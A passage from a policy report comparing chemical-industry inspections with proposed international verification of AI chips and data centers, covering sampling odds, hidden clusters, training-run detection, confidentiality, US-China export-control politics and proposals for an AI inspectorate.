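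Each chip picked has a 99% chance of still being there. The chance that all 100 chips in a sample are there is about 0.99^100, or 37%, so the inspectors have a 63% chance of finding at least one discrepancy. With a sample of 300, the chance that all are there falls to about 0.99^300, or 5%, and the chance of finding a discrepancy rises to 95%.

| Situation at the 100,000-chip site | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 |
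|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips missing | 63% | 95% |
| 1,000 chips replaced by dummies, which inspectors recognise half the time | 39% | 78% |
| 100 chips missing | 10% | 26% |

These odds hardly depend on the size of the site, so 300 checks would work about as well at a site with a million chips if 1% were missing. But that 1% would be 10,000 chips, enough for a large secret data center. Small thefts are also hard to catch. A hundred missing chips could supply five undeclared clusters above the draft's threshold, and at a site with 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to check about 2,950 for a 95% chance of discovering that any were missing.

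The inspectors must choose which chips to check from the declared list. Picking chips from the racks might reveal undeclared ones, but it would miss any that had left the building.

Some discrepancies would be innocent. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, the hypothetical site would replace about 110 chips between two 90-day updates. Just before an update, a sample of 300 chips would have a better than one-in-four chance of including one the site had honestly replaced. Inspectors would need to see the replacement records, and the inspectorate would need categories like the OPCW's, which separate small errors from serious ones.

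A count is also valid only for the day inspectors make it. If the host had the 120 hours' notice that an OCPF gets, it could bring in chips from another site and return them afterwards. Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras and guarded exits where visits are too infrequent to rule this out. Inspecting several sites on the same day would also help.

Avellar and Grunewald describe two ways to check where chips are between visits. An inspectorate could ask the owner to send in particular chips within 24 to 48 hours, which would be hard to do if the chips were in another country. Or a server at a known location could send a chip a coded message and time the reply. The chip answers using its secret key, and since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby.

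Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the signal method would cost under $1 million for software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The method works only when a chip is running and online, so it would miss diversion during shipping. A government could also defeat it by extracting the chip's key or taking over one of the servers.

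### Whether anyone has hidden a large cluster

Visits to declared data centers can't show that there are no undeclared ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same gap and relies on challenge inspections to address it. The draft treaty also allows challenge inspections, with access within 24 hours, but they would need the consensus of an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, whereas blocking a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention takes a three-quarters vote of its Executive Council.

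Large data centers are easier to find than secret chemical plants because they need so much power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because their cooling towers look out of place on small buildings. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment similar to that of a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

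The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The figure applies only to buildings that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult.

Investigators could also use sales records to look for hidden clusters, by working out how many chips are unaccounted for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million untraced. But investigators may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centers covers only 15% of the chips.

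If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock could no longer grow, and it would matter less as its chips aged. But the tracking would have to be nearly complete, because distant sites can increasingly train a model together. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes another way around the rules, in which a government could do forbidden research on a small secret cluster and use the results in a large training run at a declared site. Inspectors might notice the new methods there, but not if the large run was secret too.

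### Whether the chips do only permitted work

A chemical plant can retain traces of a product for weeks, but a chip has no such residue, and its owner can erase its memory when a job finishes. The racks also look much the same whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions.

Training can also be very fast. The draft treaty would ban runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. By its estimate, 16 H100s would take two years to do that many, or about 280,000 chip-hours. The hypothetical site with 100,000 chips could do them in under three hours if its chips worked together perfectly. In practice they wouldn't, but a run ten times slower would still take only a little more than a day.

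The threshold therefore determines how often inspectors need to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals, whose bans start at 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27 operations. A run of 10^27 operations would occupy the whole site for about 117 days, so inspectors visiting every two months could be there during it. A run of 10^24 would be short enough for the owner to schedule between visits, so periodic inspections would be almost useless against it.

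Inspectors would still have to recognise a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart favour a physical limit that would make some runs impractical. Engineers would connect the chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry text answers to users, but not the huge volume of updates that chips exchange when they train a model. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without reading any code, and cameras could show whether anyone changed the hardware later.

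This is the nearest equivalent to checking what a chemical plant's vessels can make, but slow links would also hamper legitimate work with images and video. It may also become less effective, because new training methods need much less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

The alternative is to account for everything the chips do. The operator records each job, and inspectors have a sample of jobs rerun to see whether the results match. They then add up the time the jobs took to check that none is left over for a secret run. The hypothetical site has 72 million chip-hours over 30 days, and a run of 10^24 operations would use less than 0.4% of them, so the accounts would need a margin of error smaller than that to reveal it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale uses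 could go undetected within the margin of error of power meters and similar sensors, which is one reason to limit such checks to very large projects.

Fingerprinting the site's internet traffic could make the operator's records harder to fake. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the time and a hash, a short code calculated from the data, for everything that enters or leaves a data center. If inspectors later questioned a computing job, the operator would have to show that it matches the recorded hashes. Inspectors would need other checks to find undeclared data centers.

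### How ready the proposals are

In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit first proposed checking training after it has happened, by having chips save occasional snapshots of a model for inspectors. Later proposals combine this with other methods and give visiting inspectors very different roles.

| Proposal | Role of inspectors | What it considers ready | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
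| Scher and Thiergart | Count chips, install cameras, check network limits | A chip register and counts, within a year | Rerunning jobs on computers that both sides trust; spotting disguised work |
| Baker and colleagues | None of the six main layers is a routine visit | Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Secure chips, and monitoring devices that resist cheating |
| Scher and colleagues | Stay at declared sites; approve medium-sized training runs | Inspectors, cameras and switching chips off | Finding small clusters; policing inference |
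| Ansari | One of 20 mechanisms | Physical inspection, power monitoring, export controls | Meters inside chips; proof of how a model was trained |

Baker and colleagues want six largely independent checks, so that a government would have to defeat all of them to cheat. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. The human checks could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal team. A government could probably evade the technical checks until engineers make substantial progress on them.

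The draft treaty is more optimistic because it uses inspectors in place of unfinished technology. If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch those chips off. This makes the system workable sooner but costly, because a data center earns nothing while it is off. By the draft's estimate, secure remote monitoring will take another two to five years to develop, plus time to install.

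Ansari finds that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. Meters inside chips could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. Verification may get harder in the meantime as chip production spreads to more countries. These maturity ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so secret government or company projects could be further ahead.

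The estimates also differ because they assume different opponents. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected location checks based on signal delay to take two to four years to put in place, while Avellar and Grunewald now think it could take about one. Some of that difference is due to progress, but Avellar and Grunewald mainly want to make smuggling more expensive, whereas Scher and Thiergart want to stop a government that might spend billions of dollars on cheating.

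An inspectorate could therefore begin counting declared chips within about a year of an agreement. To verify how a large data center uses its chips, it would for now need either a permanent presence there or strict limits on the equipment.

### Protecting models, customer data and chip designs

Counting serial numbers reveals little about an AI company's work. Hosts could use managed access, as chemical plants do. They could cover screens and any labels that name customers, and keep inspectors' phones and storage devices outside. Hosts would still need to leave the serial numbers visible and let inspectors test the chips the inspectors picked.

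Checks on how the chips are used come much closer to the company's main secret, its model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Scher and Thiergart propose rerunning jobs in a data center that both sides trust, which would report only whether the result matched the company's declaration. This resembles the restricted analysis of chemical samples, where the software shows a result only if it finds a listed chemical. Both methods share a weakness, because the equipment has to process all the secret information before it can give the limited answer. A leak of the weights would give away the finished model, whereas a chemical sample might reveal how to make a product.

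Inspectors could instead rely on outside signs such as power use, which don't require access to code. But a company could disguise training as inference by slowing the training somewhat. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting an inspector read the code once while measuring an approved job's power use, and then watch only for departures from that pattern.

The draft treaty's safeguards are inconsistent. To protect medical records, bank details and trade secrets, the treaty bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of a training site, and lets its technical staff see training data only under supervision, with a record of who looked at what. But the same staff may request a copy of any model whose training they monitor, and must pass everything they receive to the American and Chinese governments unfiltered. A rival government could therefore legally obtain a company's model. The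 OPCW, by contrast, must remove sensitive details from inspection reports where necessary before other governments see them. The models at risk would be medium-sized, since the draft bans larger training runs, but a treaty that allowed larger runs would need a much stricter rule.

Customers' data also needs protection during inference, because people send private documents and questions to AI models. Network limits avoid this problem because inspectors check only the cables. Traffic fingerprints keep the messages out of the inspectors' records, but if inspectors question a job, someone still has to compare the original data with the fingerprints. They would have to do this on a trusted machine that deletes the data afterwards.

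At chip factories, inspectors can count products without seeing designs. They could check sealed containers at the exits and compare the totals with shipping records. The draft treaty cites as a precedent the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving a former missile plant without entering the plant.

Chip designs become harder to protect if the treaty relies on security features inside the chips. Governments would want proof that the manufacturer had not built in a secret way around those features, and Baker and colleagues suggest scanning a chip's physical layout and comparing it with its design files. This would give inspectors the information a competitor would most like to see. Baker and colleagues also propose publishing the security features' designs so that anyone could examine them, but a government would still need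 assurance that the rest of the chip could not bypass them.

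## Whether chip and data-center inspections could be kept out of political disputes

Routine chemical inspections lasted partly because they seldom took inspectors to sites that governments were arguing about. Inspectors of AI compute could hardly avoid disputed sites, because the United States and China already treat advanced chips and the largest data centers as matters of national security. The table lists six conditions that plausibly protected the chemical inspections and shows how far each held for AI compute in early December 2026.

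| Condition | Chemical industry | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Many ordinary sites in many countries | More than 4,000 OCPFs in about 80 countries | Many small data centers, but few that matter for advanced AI |
| Modest strategic value per site | True of most plants | False for the largest sites |
| An agreed prohibition | In force since 1997 | None |
| Organized industry support | Formal US industry policy ten years before the treaty took effect | Divided and recent |
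| Trade benefits from joining | Built into the treaty | Possible, but not on offer to China |
| An inspectorate that rivals accept | The OPCW | None |

### A few companies in a few countries

Each civilian product that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls because of its possible military use has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Belfield counted this in favour of regulation, because governments could concentrate on five to ten very large companies. So few companies are easier to monitor than thousands, but a government is also more likely to defend a company against inspectors when the country has only two or three like it.

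Taiwan's status adds a diplomatic problem. TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips, chiefly in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations or a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Negotiators would need to get inspectors into Taiwan's chip factories without appearing to settle the island's status. The IAEA has inspected Taiwan's nuclear sites for decades without doing so, but the issue could still delay the talks.

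The largest data centers are also worth far more to a government than a typical chemical plant, and one may hold the weights of a model that officials regard as a military advantage. Officials would then see a visit by foreign inspectors as closer to a New START inspection of a missile base than to a check on an ink factory. Inspectors could probably visit the thousands of smaller data centers that are ordinary businesses with little objection, but they would learn little there about advanced AI.

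### Why a lottery would give less cover

Because the OPCW selects plants at random, inspectors do not have to explain why they chose a particular one. Random selection also rarely picks a plant that matters to a dispute, but this protection nearly disappears when only a few sites are important.

Suppose governments are arguing about five sites. If an inspectorate draws 170 sites a year at random from a list of 4,000, the chance that it picks none of the five is about (1 − 170/4,000)^5, or 80%, so in most years it would stay away from the disputed sites by chance. If it draws 10 sites a year from a list of 20, that chance falls to 15/20 × 14/19 × … × 6/11, or 1.6%, and it would visit at least one disputed site almost every year.

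Adding small data centers to the draw would restore the better odds, but most inspectors would then go to sites that can't train an advanced model. Weighting the draw towards sites with more chips would worsen the odds again.

With 20 important sites, an inspectorate could visit each one equally often and choose only the dates at random, so that no government could complain of being singled out. But unlike the OPCW, it could not easily replace a difficult visit with one in another country. If the United States or China closed its data centers to inspectors, much of the inspection system would stop.

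### No agreed ban

Governments have not agreed on an AI ban comparable to the one on chemical weapons, and the proposals differ a thousandfold in the size of the training runs they would prohibit. Wasil notes that the IAEA's founders shared a view of the danger because the world had seen atomic bombs used. Experts still disagree about whether and when AI will threaten global security.

American policy also favors self-regulation. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms that President Trump gave AI companies in September as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

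A limit on the largest training runs would hurt AI companies more than the chemical weapons ban hurt chemical companies. It would restrict the product that AI companies most want to sell, while chemical companies had stopped making chemical weapons before they supported a treaty. Governments might more easily agree just to declare their chips. Without a limit, however, each country would mainly learn how much computing power its rival has, and a government that was behind might prefer to keep its own total secret.

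### Export controls and chip tracking

A country can escape the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade restrictions by joining and admitting inspectors. But American controls on AI chips apply to China whether or not it accepts inspections, so they give it no reason to accept them.

The United States tightened these controls in November 2026, after Chinese companies had rented advanced chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a licence for chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limit is 12 million points on the US government's scale of processing performance. That is roughly 760 H100s.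 The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to keep companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

Congress was preparing to go further. By 4 December, its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*:

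- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines.

China denounced the bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In November, a foreign ministry spokesperson repeated that the United States was stretching the concept of national security to suppress Chinese institutions (Global Times, *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions*, 2026).

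Chinese officials have also questioned whether the chips themselves are secure. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors.

A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that a chip that responds to an international inspectorate's location signals might also reveal its location to the US government. That suspicion would make a treaty harder to verify. Inspectors could avoid the problem by counting chips by hand.

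The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would allow chips to be counted. It lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" among the acceptable methods, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that periodic visits need not be random or unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them. Many chemical inspections have the same weakness.

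A scandal at a single company can sharpen the dispute. In November, news organisations reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been in a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Lawmakers and advocates said the news made tighter chip laws more likely, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). China's government called the spying claims groundless and a pretext for a technological "blockade", according to AFP's *China says US using spy claims to justify technology 'blockade'* (2026). A similar story about one of the thousands of companies that host chemical inspectors would have mattered far less to the OPCW.

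A trade incentive could still work if the United States changed its offer. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which countries could import the best chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of advanced AI. The agreement would resemble the chemical treaty's trade rules, but Congress would have to let certified Chinese buyers have chips it is now trying to deny them. The offer may also be losing value, because Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

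### What companies already accept

The case that inspections could be kept out of political disputes is stronger on the commercial side, where companies already tolerate checks that are in some ways more intrusive than a chemical inspection. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the location and identity of their chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers to check that its products are where they are allowed to be.

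Nvidia reportedly wants customer lists from neoclouds before it allocates any chips. A chemical company can keep such a list at the plant.

Companies accept such demands because they want the chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. He also worried that the new licence rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". An international inspectorate might appeal to companies like his. If the United States agreed to accept the inspectorate's certificates, an honest Malaysian data center could prove where its chips were and avoid some of the delay it faces because of its location.

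Uniform rules could attract AI developers too. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. According to *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (Sofi, 2026), the company argued that one developer's restraint achieves little when competitors carry on. That is an argument for rules that bind every company. Chemical manufacturers reasoned much the same way in 1991, when they asked governments to spread inspections across more plants.

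The chip industry has not yet united behind inspections as chemical manufacturers did. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia's public support for stricter compliance came after the scandal had put it under pressure from Congress, so that support may weaken when the pressure eases.

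These examples also involve a supplier with scarce goods and a government that can punish violations. Neoclouds might resist if they could buy comparable chips from a company that asked fewer questions. And a company that lets Nvidia in has not agreed to admit a team that reports to an organisation with China on its governing council. Drug and biotechnology companies were used to domestic regulators but still fought visits under the proposed biological weapons protocol.

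### The audits promised under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company that develops advanced models should set up four layers of checks. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. An internal team tests those controls, and an independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether they work. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

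The companies later agreed with the administration's AI task force to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor may therefore start work a month before the company finishes the standards it will be audited against. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

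| | Accord audit | Nvidia's customer check | OPCW industry inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends the inspectors | The AI company hires them | Nvidia | An international organisation |
| What they check | Whether safety controls work | Whether chips are where they should be | Whether a state's declaration is correct |
| Who gets the results | A committee of the company's board | Nvidia | The host government; other members get general results |
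| What makes the company cooperate | A voluntary promise | Its need for chips | National law, under a treaty |

A company has more control over its secrets in an accord audit than in an international inspection. It can choose an auditor it trusts, write confidentiality into the contract and sue over a leak. It could not choose international inspectors, who would normally have legal immunity.

The results would also do little to reassure another government. Chinese officials have no obvious reason to trust an auditor that an American company chose and paid, and no Chinese company signed the accord. A trustworthy audit might show that OpenAI's safety controls work, but it would not show that the United States has declared all its large data centers. Microsoft and Amazon, which own many of those data centers, are not among the six signatories.

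The accord could still help prepare for inspections. Auditors would gain experience working inside AI companies, and the companies would get used to keeping records for outsiders. The six companies have also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Those meetings could become something like the forum through which chemical manufacturers advised negotiators, but only if the companies decided they wanted a treaty.

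### The Alva Myrdal Centre's proposals

In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University brought together about 60 people, from graduate students to arms control professionals, to study its arms control data for two days. Two teams analyzed the same 99 verification mechanisms, from agreements made between 1959 and 2015, and reached different recommendations.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, propose a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, especially in how it involves industry. It would have three layers:

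- a monitoring network that draws on electricity-grid data, chip export records, patterns in the use of cloud services, and data that companies volunteer;
- on-site inspections, which could follow an anomaly or a member's request, or be routine visits to the most important sites;
- a new kind of challenge inspection, which unusual computing activity would set off automatically.

Governments have not requested challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the third layer is meant to avoid that problem. No state would have to accuse another, so a powerful ally could not protect a violator by scaring off accusers.

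In the data, states inspect each other in 95% of the mechanisms in two-party treaties. International bodies provide the inspectors in 47% of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties, and they use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national inspectors do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues take this as strong precedent for an international inspectorate with continuous monitoring, but it is weaker than that because states still inspect each other in the other 53% of multilateral mechanisms. If an AI treaty began with only the United States and China, the closer precedent would be national inspectors, as in New START. The figures also cover only how negotiators designed inspections, so they don't show which designs survived a crisis.

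Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues recommend in *Who Watches?* that governments first oversee AI labs directly and build an international inspectorate over the longer term. Starting with direct oversight is more realistic, since a government can compel a company on its own territory. But the two-party treaties in the data are between states, so they provide little evidence of how well a government would oversee a lab. Domestic oversight, however good, would also give a rival government no way to check the results.

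Chennery and colleagues also found that international bodies account for 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections but only 21% of all mechanisms. They infer that an institution's credibility matters most when states distrust each other. That is plausible, but a mechanism that exists on paper may never be used, and the OPCW's own challenge inspections never have been.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave aside whether the United States and China would agree to a treaty, and acknowledge several practical problems. OPCW and IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it limits employment to seven years. An AI inspectorate with the same rules might train inspectors who then leave to work for the companies it inspects.

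AI capabilities also change every 6 to 24 months, by one estimate, so inspectors would continually need new procedures. Each revision would give governments a chance to reopen old arguments. If members moved as slowly as they have on the OPCW's method for choosing which "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs) to inspect, the rules for AI would be out of date long before members agreed on them.

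A cluster of chips can train either a medical model or a cyberweapon. Most chemical industry inspections also concern products with ordinary uses, so contrasting chips with sarin, which has no civilian use, overstates the difference. The harder problem is that AI inspectors might have to judge whether a model's abilities are dangerous, whereas chemical inspectors can test for a substance.

### Four ways to make inspections more durable

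Inspections would need no accuser if sites were selected automatically, either on a schedule that covered every large site or in response to alarms. A schedule is simpler and harder to dispute. Alarms could catch more violations, but they would also produce many false alarms. If an inspectorate monitored 500 data centers and each set off a false alarm on one day in a thousand, there would be about 180 false alarms a year, almost as many as all the industry inspections the OPCW now carries out. Governments would argue about how sensitive the alarms should be, and every alarm would cast suspicion on somebody. The inspectorate could mix alarm-triggered visits with routine ones and keep the reason for each visit confidential, but a host that received three visits in a month would probably still guess that an alarm had prompted some of them.

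Keeping accusations separate from routine inspections worked reasonably well for the chemical industry because most accusations concerned places other than the plants under routine inspection. In AI, the data center under suspicion might also be due for a routine visit. A treaty could require routine visits to continue during an investigation, but a government that felt threatened could close the site to both kinds of inspector, as Iran did at nuclear sites. Governments might also leave the separate channel for accusations unused, as they have with challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

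Prepaid funding would protect inspections against the kind of cash shortage that stopped OPCW operations in December 2026. Under the United Nations scale, the United States and China would together owe about 42% of the budget, so either could cause a crisis by paying late. Members could instead deposit two years' money before inspections began, or charge a small fee on each advanced chip. The amounts need not be large, since the OPCW's annual budget would buy only about 3% of the chips in a data center with 100,000 H100s. But legislatures value their yearly control over spending, and with prepayment, members would lose a peaceful way to pressure an inspectorate that performed badly. With a chip fee, a handful of companies would pay most of the cost of their own inspections. Prepayment also wouldn't help if a government refused inspectors visas or kept them out of a site.

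**Early trial inspections** could begin without a treaty. Belfield includes trial audits of data centers among the steps towards an international agency, and governments rehearsed chemical inspections in a similar way. Two governments could start with an older data center that holds no valuable models, and test whether foreign inspectors can count its chips without seeing customers' data. The companies would learn what a visit costs, and negotiators would hear their objections while the rules could still change. However, a trial with a willing host that has nothing to hide is a poor test of how a government will behave in a crisis, and an easy success could make a treaty look more durable than it is. Trials are most useful for finding procedures that companies can't accept. The lessons would go out of date sooner than they did for chemical plants, so governments would need to repeat the trials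 as the equipment changed.
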